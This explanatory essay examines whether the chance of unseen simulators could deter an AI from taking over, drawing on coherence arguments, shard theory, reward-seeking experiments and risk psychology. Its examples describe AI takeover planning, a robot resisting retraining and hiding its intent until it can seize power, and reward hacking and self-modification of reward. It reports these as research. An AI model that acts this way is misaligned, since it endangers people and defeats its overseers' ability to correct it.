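Thornley's example is a person who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the extra dollar makes no difference, the person has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. Someone with such a gap could lose money by swapping the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. They can avoid this by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down,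 so after giving up the egg they would keep the album. Thornley shows that an agent never has to act against a preference to follow this rule if its preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer.

An AI could have this kind of gap between taking the Earth and a chance of receiving planets from simulators. Raising the offer from ten planets to eleven might then have no effect on the AI, and it could still avoid every money pump designed to exploit the gap.

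Bales suspects that a money pump can still support completeness if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave. Thornley says the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps gives one for each axiom. Bales draws on the same book but doesn't count the one for continuity, because it doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales mainly doubts that anyone would bother to make an AI completely immune to money pumps. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like the fruit trader's. For example, Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Boards survive this because a money pump only works if someone knows about the circle, wants to exploit it, and has the right goods to trade. Most people who take advantage of others use lies, threats or better information, and satisfying the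 axioms doesn't protect against those.

Making an AI immune to exploitation can also take an impossible amount of computation, because the AI would have to calculate expected utilities over a detailed model of the world. Developers might save the AI more money by putting the same effort into teaching it about finance. Bales expects pressure towards behaviour that roughly fits the axioms, mostly in situations that the AI often encounters and where others might exploit it. Decisions about simulators don't come up often, and others are unlikely to exploit the AI through them.

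### The pressure that remains

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks that critics have taken too much from Shah's result. She points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that a pressure can make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She also argues that what happens inside an agent matters as well as what it does. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the rest and the other arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the arguing couple has a reason to change something.

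Her example of an AI in the second position is an assistant that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership included. We could say the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if some of its internal workings favour saving the user's money, they conflict with the workings that led to the purchases. The assistant and its developers then both have a reason to correct the fault, and a rival product without it would have an advantage.

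Grace guesses that such corrections usually leave an agent with similar aims that it pursues less wastefully. She admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, but it has evidently not been strong enough to make humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

Since 2025, some defenders of coherence arguments have relied less on trades and more on the long tasks that developers now train AIs to do. A system can't finish a project that takes weeks if it keeps changing its goal, and training by reward penalizes plans that go in circles. In 2026 one defender argued that AIs with circular preferences could not have carried out the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sceptics reply that a system can stick to one aim throughout a task and still have conflicting habits that lead it to pursue a different aim on the next. The argument from long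 tasks gives good reason to expect persistence, but it has little bearing on how AIs treat one-in-a-billion risks, since an AI can ignore those and still finish a long project.

An AI might also make itself consistent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, repeat AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that a somewhat irrational AI would make more progress towards almost any goal by making itself rational, provided that others did not treat it worse as a result. Self-modification should tend to end in consistency, because an AI that reflects on itself has reason to keep fixing its inconsistencies until none remain.

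However, an inconsistent agent has to judge any repair to its preferences by those same inconsistent preferences. The fruit trader could avoid passing on its circular preferences by building a successor that prefers apples to bananas. But that successor would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, and the trader, which prefers bananas, would see this as paying to be worse off. Bales uses a case like this to argue that an AI might not want its successors to satisfy the axioms.

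### What it costs to ignore small risks

Suppose that an AI treats any risk below one in a billion as zero. A rival offers it one paperclip to accept a 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of losing ten billion paperclips. The risk is only half the AI's threshold, so it accepts, even though the expected loss is five paperclips. If it accepts two billion independent risks like this, its chance of suffering at least one loss is

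1 − (1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁰)^2,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63%

where *e* is about 2.718. The AI collects two billion paperclips and loses ten billion on average.

A lottery makes the loss certain. Suppose that exactly one of two billion tickets will win, and for each ticket the rival gives the AI one paperclip in return for a promise of ten billion if that ticket is drawn. If the AI considers each ticket separately, it treats every promise as free and ends up with eight billion fewer paperclips whichever ticket wins.

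Systems that handle billions of transactions face many small risks, so developers and rivals would have good reason to look for this fault. But the AI could fix it without becoming a maximizer, by adding up all the risks it expects to take and applying its threshold to the total.

The same AI might have to decide how to group possible simulators. If it imagines a hundred kinds of simulator who would reward mercy and gives each a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, it ignores them all when it considers them separately. But their combined probability is 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times its threshold. The threshold rule doesn't specify which way of counting is right.

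Reflection would not necessarily remove the threshold either. An AI that reviews its own rules can see that a 63 percent chance of a large loss is worth avoiding. But if a further change would help only in a single scenario with a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the AI judges that benefit by its current rule and gives it no value.

### Whether ignoring simulators would be punished

The arguments of Shah, Thornley, Bales and Grace suggest that coherence pressure would do little to correct an AI that ignores simulators. None of them draws this inference, because they were writing about AI in general.

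A rival can exploit a mistake only if it can profit from it. Someone can charge the fruit trader for each swap, but nobody inside a world can settle a bet on whether that world is a simulation unless the simulators intervene. A choice is dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Taking the Earth isn't dominated, because sparing humans turns out better if simulators are watching and worse if they aren't. An AI can therefore choose either option without violating any axiom.

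Training has the same gap, because the hidden tests that can lower an AI's score all come from ordinary observers. An AI in base reality that restrains itself because of simulators gets nothing in return, but by Matolcsi's figures it also gives up too little to decide most contests with rival AIs. The larger danger may be that if an AI is known to pay attention to simulators, everyone has a reason to claim to speak for them.

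In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Stephen Casper (2020) defends the hypothesis that even a superintelligence could have a flaw in its decision-making that causes obvious failures in rare situations but hardly any elsewhere. If ignoring simulators is a flaw, it fits this description.

In one of Casper's examples, an expected-utility maximizer predictably loses money. A predictor puts a debt of $1 in the box it expects the agent to choose and $3 in another, then offers the agent a choice of one. An agent that follows causal decision theory treats the contents as already fixed. However likely it thinks each arrangement is, at least one box has an expected value of $1 or more, so it plays, and it loses $1 every time. Simulators who could run an AI's code in advance could predict its choices in the same way, so becoming a maximizer would not necessarily protect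 the AI from them.

The best reply is that training might never produce a separate attitude toward simulators. A system that learns one general method for weighing risks would apply it to simulators too, unless something taught it to make an exception. The possibility of unseen watchers could then deter the AI as a side effect of skills that training rewards for other reasons. Whether this happens depends on how widely the learned method applies, which coherence arguments can't settle.

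### Coherent agents that still take the Earth

Even a perfectly coherent AI might not be deterrable. The axioms constrain how it combines its credences with its values, but put almost no limits on what those credences and values are. It could satisfy every axiom, have a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ in watchers who reward mercy, and still destroy humanity.

It could also have bounded utility, a value scale with a ceiling. Suppose an AI values *n* real planets at *n* / (*n* + 1,000), so that ten planets are worth about 0.01, a thousand are worth 0.5, and no number is worth a full 1. In base reality it expects to control a million planets, and losing one would lower its score by about one-billionth. If it is in a simulation, it has no real planets, and a gift of ten would raise its score by about 0.01. It would accept Matolcsi's offer if its credence that it was in a simulation were about one in ten million,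 whereas an AI that values every planet equally would need a credence of 1/11.

The ceiling makes this AI easier to deter with ten planets, but it also limits the effect of larger promises. No reward is worth more than 1 to the AI, so no promise can deter it if its credence in simulators is below about one in a billion. Other bounded AIs would be much harder to deter. For example, an AI might care only about completing a single project, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0. If sparing humans lowers its chance of success in base reality from 99 to 90 percent, *c* is 0.09 and *G* is at most 1. No reward from simulators could then persuade it to spare humans if its credence in them is below about 8 percent.

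A maximizer might even change its values to make itself harder to threaten. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that at first wanted only paperclips but has come to value human lives as well. It realises that anyone who can credibly threaten to kill many people, or to destroy many paperclips, could force it to change its values in a way it currently considers a loss. So it rewrites its utility function to make giving in to blackmail enormously bad, and lets potential blackmailers see the change. It expects to be better off by its original values, because blackmailers would no longer gain from threatening it. An AI will usually want such a change only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, cares how other agents treat it, and has a utility function that they can at least partly observe. Simulators who run its code could observe that function completely.

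The same kind of change could protect an AI against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence promises or threatens something so enormous that a maximizer pays up despite being almost sure that the stranger is lying. Bales doubts that the mugging would work reliably even on an AI that considers some outcome infinitely valuable. Before handing over £100 for a promise of infinite value, the AI would ask whether there was a better way to pursue infinite value with the money, and there probably would be. A rule against giving in to threats would also protect the AI from simulators who threaten to punish it, but would give it no reason to refuse an offer like Matolcsi's, which is meant to leave it better off.

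In Miller and colleagues' story, an AI begins to give weight to its programmers' wishes because it expects them to switch it off otherwise. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Its bargain with ordinary observers saves the humans without the AI ever having to consider whether it is in a simulation.

An agent could also have a principled reason to disregard remote possibilities without using a fixed threshold. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes that agents should reject an option only if it is stochastically dominated, meaning that some alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching at least one. On its own, this rule settles few choices. If the AI thinks it is probably in base reality, taking the Earth gives it a better chance of gaining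 at least one planet, but sparing humans gives it a better chance of gaining at least ten, so neither option dominates.

Tarsney shows that the rule requires more of an agent that is very unsure how much value exists in the parts of the world it can't affect. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might have no idea how many paperclips distant civilizations have made. This uncertainty spreads out the possible totals under each option. If there is enough of it, the option with the higher expected value gives a better chance of reaching any given total. This takes much more uncertainty when the higher expected value depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. With the right amount of background uncertainty, the rule could therefore require an AI to accept Matolcsi's offer at a credence of 20 percent, but leave it free to ignore simulators that it gives a one-in-a-billion chance of existing.

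## An AI trained to want diamonds

If developers and rivals have little reason to correct an AI that ignores simulators, the AI will keep whatever attitude to simulators it acquired in training. Shard theory tries to describe what an AI acquires in training. It treats a trained agent as a collection of shards, which are learned influences on decisions, each active only in the kinds of situation that formed it. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the theory, described in detail how shards might form.

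In the story, developers train a robot to want diamonds, and it eventually kills everyone and makes a huge number of diamonds. Turner counts this as a success. He wanted to know whether simple training could give an AI a chosen goal that would survive as the AI became smarter. He chose diamonds so he could ask this without first settling what people value. He made up the details, and he thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language models than from a robot like this.

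### How rewards could produce a shard

The robot's network first learns to predict a large amount of text, images and other data, so it has a concept of a diamond before anyone rewards it. It then learns to imitate people doing tasks, including some who walk towards diamonds because they want them. After that, the developers reward it for approaching diamonds.

Each reward makes the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations. Because the network already has a signal for a nearby diamond, the simplest adjustment is to connect that signal to walking, which gives a rule like "if a diamond is near, approach it". The robot might instead learn to approach anything shiny. To prevent this, the developers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the robot for approaching. The robot hasn't yet learned that it is in training, so it can't pretend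 to prefer diamonds to protect some other goal.

The tasks then become harder, with mazes and chess games that end near a diamond. Maze-solving habits help only in mazes, but a diamond is present at every reward, so every task strengthens the diamond shard, and it becomes active in most situations. The robot also acquires a shard for gaining power, which is useful in many tasks, and weak shards for human approval and for reward itself.

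The developers also offer the robot gambles. They penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for choosing a 50 percent chance of five, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. Turner expects this to make the robot more like a diamond maximizer, at least in situations it represents similarly. But the robot may not represent a one-in-a-billion chance that someone is simulating the universe in much the same way as a coin toss for five diamonds.

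Once the robot makes plans, each active shard makes it more or less likely to adopt a given plan, and stronger shards have more influence. Turner calls this bidding, a metaphor for many small influences inside a network.

### Why the robot wants diamonds and not reward

The training algorithm used only reward to adjust the network, yet the robot ends up wanting diamonds. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, published earlier in 2022, argues that we should expect this. His example is someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Those were mostly about the friends, the shop and the food rather than reward, so the person becomes keener on pizza with friends but hardly any keener on reward.

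He applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts away trash. Once the robot understands the button, it could seize the button and press it all day. But it has learned to make decisions about trash and can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that neglects trash. It might still want to control the button to stop anyone else from changing its values.

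Turner rejects the objection that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that seek it, arguing that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects equally. Evolution likewise selected people for spreading their genes without making that their main aim.

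Turner has since narrowed the claim. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward always strengthens the computations that led to it, saying instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a network directly from the rewards its actions earn, without using a model of the world to search for rewarding futures. He accepts that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from explicitly searching for reward. AIXI, the ideal agent in Nelson's calculation, is such a system, but Turner doubts that training will produce anything like it.

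He reconsidered the argument again in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, after language models had become notorious for cheating on their tasks. He points out that most of this cheating consists of unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers to a program's tests directly into the program, and that models interfere with the reward itself much less often. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a Claude model to do this, the model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

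However, Turner gave up one of his original arguments, which assumed that an agent would form its main values before it knew anything about reward. A language model has read about reward before anyone starts rewarding it, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that training by reward won't produce it spontaneously.

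Training can strengthen an AI's habit of thinking about how a grader will score its answer, because doing so can improve the score, but thinking about simulators almost never improves it.

### What happens to the thought of a simulator

Suppose the robot can now take over the world, and it realizes that simulators might shut it down for doing so. According to shard theory, this thought won't change what the robot does unless one of its shards responds to it. No simulator ever visibly rewarded the robot, so it probably has no shard concerned with simulators.

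The diamond shard could respond indirectly, through planning. Turner imagines that the robot has by now learned a general way to plan, by drafting a rough plan, predicting its consequences and revising it until it leads to more diamonds. Planning this way leads the robot to seize the world's server farms, even though nobody rewarded it for seizing one. It could use the same method to predict that taking the Earth would lead to a shutdown, and so to fewer diamonds.

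The planner already restrains the robot around ordinary observers. When the robot first becomes able to steal diamonds from its developers, it sees that stealing them would be unwise, so it waits until it can take over. Simulators could restrain it in the same way if its predictions included them. But the robot might resemble Nelson's AI with a fixed rule of acting as though it were not simulated, and its planner might never include simulators in its predictions.

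The numbers in this illustration are invented. The robot must either spare humans or take the Earth. Three shards bid for or against each plan, and the robot adopts the plan with the higher total. It believes there is a 20 percent chance that simulators are watching, and that they will shut it down if it takes the Earth but let it carry on if it doesn't.

| Shard | Spare humans | Take the Earth, if no shard responds to the thought | Take the Earth, if the diamond shard responds |
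|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | 4 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Power | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Human approval | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 5.8 |

If the diamond shard responds only to the diamonds that a plan would obviously bring, total bids favor taking the Earth by 7 to 6, and the robot takes it. If the shard works through the planner, it reduces its bid for taking the Earth by a fifth, because the plan has a one-in-five chance of yielding no diamonds. Total bids then favor sparing humans by 6 to 5.8, and the robot spares them. It would do so whenever its credence that the plan will yield no diamonds was above 1/6.

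Even then, the diamond shard still favours taking the Earth, by 4.8 to 4. The thought of simulators only weakens that preference enough for the approval shard to outweigh it. Without the approval shard, the robot would take the Earth by 7.8 to 5, and it would need a credence above 2/3 to change its mind. Whether the deterrence argument works on this robot therefore depends partly on the approval shard, which has nothing to do with simulators.

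The power shard can also raise the credence the robot needs before it spares the Earth. Suppose again that there is no approval shard, and that the diamond shard now bids in exact proportion to diamonds. If the robot expects to make a million planets' worth, sparing the Earth lowers that shard's bid by only a millionth. On its own, the diamond shard would then favour sparing the Earth at any credence above one in a million. But if the power shard still bids 3 for taking the Earth and 1 for sparing it, whatever the simulators might do, the robot needs a credence of about 1/3, which is more than 300,000 times higher.

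All this assumes that the robot cares about simulated diamonds, unlike a paperclip maximizer that counts only real paperclips. Turner lists a similar problem among his open questions. The robot might at first think of itself as a body that can stand near a diamond, then discover that it is a program running across a server farm. Nobody knows whether it would still want to be near diamonds after that.

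### Carrying out values or searching for a high score

Turner expects smart agents to plan, but he distinguishes an agent that carries out its values from one that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. Someone who values time with friends could look for the plan that would make them feel most certain of having spent time with friends, which might be a vivid daydream. A person who cares about their friends would reject that plan because they can predict that they would be spending the time alone, an objection that an agent seeking only the highest score would not have.

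People also consider only a tiny part of what they could do. Quintin Pope, another leading shard theorist, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that human values shape which plans come to mind as well as how people rank them. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters rescuing her and don't usually think of an explosion that throws her body clear of the building.

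An agent like this has to think of a far-fetched possibility before it can act on it, and its shards may seldom lead it to do so. An agent that searches widely for the highest score is more exposed to such possibilities. If it compares a million stories about who might be watching, it will tend to act on the one that best combines a large promised payoff with plausibility. That story may rank highest only because the agent overestimated it, and this mistake becomes more likely as the agent compares more stories. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Turner allows that agents with shards might suffer from it a little. A wide search would make an AI easier to deter, but also more likely to imagine a simulator who wants humans dead.

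### How shards might merge into a utility function

The main objection is that a smart agent wouldn't stay a collection of shards. In Turner's own story, the shards eventually disappear. The robot notices that it sometimes stops to look at nearby diamonds and misses a brief chance to acquire a hundred more elsewhere. It could collect the distant ones first and look at the nearby ones afterwards. A common policy would serve every shard better, so the robot rewrites itself to follow a single utility function. Turner calls this a "values handshake".

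In the comments on one of his later posts, a reader asked whether agents with shards would usually end up as something like expected-utility maximizers. Turner agreed that a wide range of them would, but thought this a fairly mild claim. He imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds and keeps daydreaming at work about dogs. It would get more of both if it stopped, so it has reason to change. But it would use its existing shards to judge any proposed utility function by its foreseeable results. It would reject one that filled half the universe with tiny dog-like objects, because it never wanted that. He also thought the agent wouldn't spend much computation on strange situations it didn't expect to meet, and would mainly remove conflicts from the life it expected to lead.

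The reader replied that an explicit utility function covering everything would be the surest way to prevent conflicts, including in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier for the AI to merge with other AIs. The shards might not be very smart and could choose a bad function by mistake. Competition might also force an AI to become more like a maximizer before it was ready, just as humans find it hard to stop their AI race. The reader admitted that nobody could be sure of this outcome, but knew of no other kind of motivation that came as close to remaining stable when an agent reflected on it. Turner granted that people will build AIs that plan over long periods, but denied that we can infer much from this about how those AIs will work inside.

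This disagreement matters a great deal for how an AI would treat simulators. If Turner is right about where agents bother to become consistent, an AI could resolve every conflict in its values that affects its ordinary work and still not have worked out its attitude to simulators, because it doesn't expect to meet them. The reader's AI, by contrast, would have to decide how to treat them, because its utility function would cover every situation.

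Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, describes a different route to consistency in *Value systematization*. An agent systematizes its values when it learns to see them as special cases of a simpler value with a wider scope. The robot might start with separate wishes to look at diamonds, stand near them and make them, then come to see all three as parts of a single wish for as many diamonds as possible. One reader asked why an agent would bother, since people often follow whichever feeling is stronger at the time. Another doubted that humans who claim to have systematized their values really have, saying that many self-described hardcore utilitarians seem more like people whose stated theory conflicts with the rest of their minds.

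### Whether the merger would come too late

These changes matter for humanity only if they happen before the AI decides to kill everyone. In Turner's story, most of them happen afterwards. The robot first becomes able to reflect on its own thinking and takes steps to stop further training from changing its values. It then takes over and kills everyone. It experiments on itself and merges its shards only once it has no rivals, so everyone is already dead by the time it becomes a maximizer that might worry about simulators. An AI would likewise have to find Matolcsi's offer persuasive while it is still young.

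The robot's precautions could make it even harder to deter. It rejects any change to itself that it expects to reduce the number of diamonds. If its forecasts leave out simulators, it would expect that learning to take them seriously would make it give up a planet for nothing in return, so it would block the change.

Ngo thinks at least part of the process happens earlier. In his view, systematization is the most plausible way for an AI to acquire the kind of broad goal that makes taking over the world attractive. If he is right, an AI that attempts a takeover would already have turned many local wishes into a general one. But it still might not be a maximizer. It could want as many diamonds as possible throughout the universe and still treat a one-in-a-billion chance as zero, because how widely a value applies doesn't determine how an agent handles small probabilities.

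A fast enough AI might also do all its reflecting in the days before a takeover, which would reverse Turner's order. Developers couldn't easily arrange this. *shard theory alignment requires magic*, a critique of Turner's approach, argues that nobody knows how to make the right shards form before an AI becomes able to lock in its values. A solution may exist, but people might not find it in time. Without one, they can't ensure that an AI learns to weigh remote possibilities before it stops accepting changes.

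### How well shard theory describes real networks

Much of the case for shard theory comes from how humans learn. Pope argues that the brain learns mainly by predicting sensory input, while simple inborn reward circuits strengthen some kinds of thought and action. Developers train language models in a similar way. If people acquire a mixture of values that depend on the situation, neural networks might do so too.

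Pope described an experiment that shows one way the comparison is inexact. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that made their bodies react as if they were severely short of salt. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although their every experience of it had been unpleasant. Pope's explanation, which follows the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, is that a rat's genes build in a predictor of salty tastes. The predictor learns where salt is, and a separate inborn circuit makes those places attractive when the body needs salt. On this account, evolution had prepared the rats for a need they had never experienced. An ordinary network has no such inborn circuit for simulators, so its developers would have to build one or hope that its general planning served the same purpose.

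Researchers rewarded a game-playing neural network for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Turner regards videos of similar failures as weak to moderate support for shard theory. Such failures show that a network can learn something other than what its designers rewarded, but a single mistaken goal could explain them just as well as a collection of shards.

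Nate Soares, who also objected to Matolcsi's offer, criticized the diamond story in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*. He thought the training would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. Even if it produced something smarter, he thought careless training would leave it with goals about glittering things, finely cut stones or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why those goals would replace a diamond goal rather than exist alongside it. But he agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly, and considered this one of the most likely ways for his story to go wrong.

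A commenter on the original story questioned whether early shards would shape everything a larger network learns later, which Turner's story depends on. Each training step changes a larger network less, so early lessons may have less influence on later ones. Large networks may also strengthen every rule that would have worked, instead of building on whichever came first. The commenter added that larger networks usually train on more data, which might cancel the effect.

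The most direct recent test concerns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents said that the program grading the model's code preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred ordinary loops. The second copy's documents said the reverse. If the first copy used list comprehensions in 70 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the model would have a "grader gap" of 40 points.

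The grader gap tended to widen as the run went on, but when the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. The researchers found a similar pattern in tests of honesty, including one in which the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

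This result fits poorly with Turner's expectation that a shard for reward would be weak, although it doesn't meet the terms of his prediction, which requires a system to interfere with the reward signal itself. Shard theory can easily explain the result. A grader was present at every reward, as the diamond was in the story, so every task could strengthen a shard for pleasing graders. The experiment also shows that beliefs about a watcher can change a trained network's behaviour even when the network learned them only from documents. But the watcher was a grader, and training had rewarded the model for satisfying graders, so it's much less clear that documents about simulators would have the same effect.

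Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains why training might favour a single goal like this over a collection of shards. A way of thinking that helps in every task is strengthened more often than one that helps in only a few. But a mixture of narrower motives could earn equally high rewards. An AI that cares only about its reward for the current task would probably attend closely to observers, and might act as though it were still in training long after its release, but it would have no use for ten planets. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that many AIs of this general type would be satisfied with modest or trivial resources, so their developers might be able to offer them more than any simulator could.

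*Fitness-Seekers* also mentions a speculative case in which the possibility of unseen watchers would encourage an AI takeover instead of deterring it. An AI might believe that it is in a simulation run by a future AI that has already taken over and rewards those who help with the takeover. An AI that readily responds to the possibility of unseen graders could respond to this possibility too.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, considers what would follow if networks do contain a tangle of strange motives. He is responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI would take over and create a world humans would find worthless. Carlsmith isn't sure that AI motives are so alien, because language models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training. When he wrote the essay,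 he knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had gone rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. AIs that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so for reasons people can recognize, such as finishing a task.

Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI motives will remain alien in important ways, but thinks this need not be fatal, because an AI doesn't have to want the same future as humans if it reliably refuses to seize power. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, yet they are often reliable enough to use. In the bidding example, a shard that bid −10 against any plan that involved killing people would protect humanity whether or not the robot ever thought about simulators. But he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such refusals from an AI smarter than humans. Alien motives also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation,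 including how it would react to the idea that someone is simulating it.

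## Learners that know rare events only from experience

Training gives an AI no direct experience of simulators, and people who learn about a risk only from experience often act as though it didn't exist. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give the example of a doctor who ignores published statistics and relies on personal experience. If a vaccine causes seizures in 2 of every 10,000 children, the doctor must vaccinate 3,466 children to have an even chance of seeing a case. A parent who reads about the seizures in a leaflet may worry more than the odds warrant. An AI trained only by reward is like the doctor, but a language model has also read about simulators, as the parent has read about seizures.

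### Sampling gambles and reading the odds

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, measured this difference with 100 students in Haifa. They used six choices between gambles and gave each student three of them. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their odds. The other half saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked, with every press drawing one outcome at random. Once they felt ready, they chose which button to play for real money. These are four of the six choices:

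| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In the second row, most readers accepted a certain loss to avoid a rare large one, while most samplers took the risk. Across all six choices, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and each difference was consistent with samplers giving the rare outcome less weight. Only 25 students in each group faced each choice, and one of the six differences wasn't statistically significant.

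The samplers stopped early, after a median of 15 draws across both buttons. In the third row, 18 of the 25 never saw the prize of 32. Students' choices depended heavily on what they happened to see. All 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than its odds predicted risked it, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as predicted. Recent draws also seemed to count for more. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of the final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half, so a rare event could lose influence even after someone had seen it.

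### How much small samples explain

Fox and Hadar (2006) argued in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* that small samples explained almost the whole result. If 100 people each draw eight times from a gamble with a 2.5 percent chance of a prize, about 82 of them will see no prize. Those people ignore the prize because they don't know it exists, not because they give it too little weight. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original choices using the frequencies each student had seen, most choices fitted prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. In a replication, 46 students' estimates of the odds also closely matched what they had seen.

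Later work supports much of this but not all of it. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. When people decided when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36 percent of trials. But a gap averaging 14.8 points remained in experiments that reduced or removed sampling error, for instance by making people draw 100 times. The individual results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, and some of the methods altered the task in other ways. Wulff and colleagues therefore also examined ordinary trials in which the frequencies people saw happened to be close to the true odds, and they still found a gap in five of the six problems with enough data.

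The evidence that recent draws count for more is weaker. Of 21 studies, ten found this effect, nine found no effect and two found the opposite. The gap was also about 20 points when one option was certain, but by one measure it nearly vanished when both were risky.

Experience can even make people too cautious. Hertwig and Wulff describe the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* found experimentally that people neglected a rare outcome less when it was also extreme, as a shutdown by simulators would be. But the hot-stove effect requires at least one bad experience, and an AI deciding whether to take over has had no experience with simulators.

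### Events that training never contains

Training by reward adjusts a network only in response to episodes that took place, where an episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. An outcome that never occurs therefore contributes nothing directly to what the network learns. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in each episode, the probability that it is absent from 500 episodes is

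0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

About 61 percent of learners with this much experience would not have encountered the disaster. The other 39 percent would have encountered it at least twice as often as its true rate predicts, and might become too cautious. After 5,000 episodes, fewer than 1 percent would not have encountered it.

Longer training can correct a learner's neglect of rare events if it neglects them only because they are rare. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) describes a simple learner that trained for 500,000 episodes, any of which could end in catastrophe. Its estimates of each situation's value had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the correct values. It had many chances to encounter catastrophe because it started each episode in a random situation and chose half of its moves by a rule that includes random exploration.

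No amount of training would give an AI experience of simulators who step in only after a takeover, because developers don't let a system conquer the world during training. This is true whether the chance that such simulators exist is 90 percent or one in a billion. Even the million simulations that Matolcsi proposed would add nothing to the AI's experience before it decides whether to take over.

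Larger punishments wouldn't help either, as *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows with a constructed example. An agent chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and an unsafe one that earns 1 but causes 1 unit of harm. It learns only from a model of the world, and the model's data happened to contain no harm, so the model predicts zero harm from both actions. The training method multiplies the predicted harm by a penalty and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the penalty each time real harm occurs, but any penalty multiplied by zero is still zero, so the agent goes on choosing the unsafe action forever.

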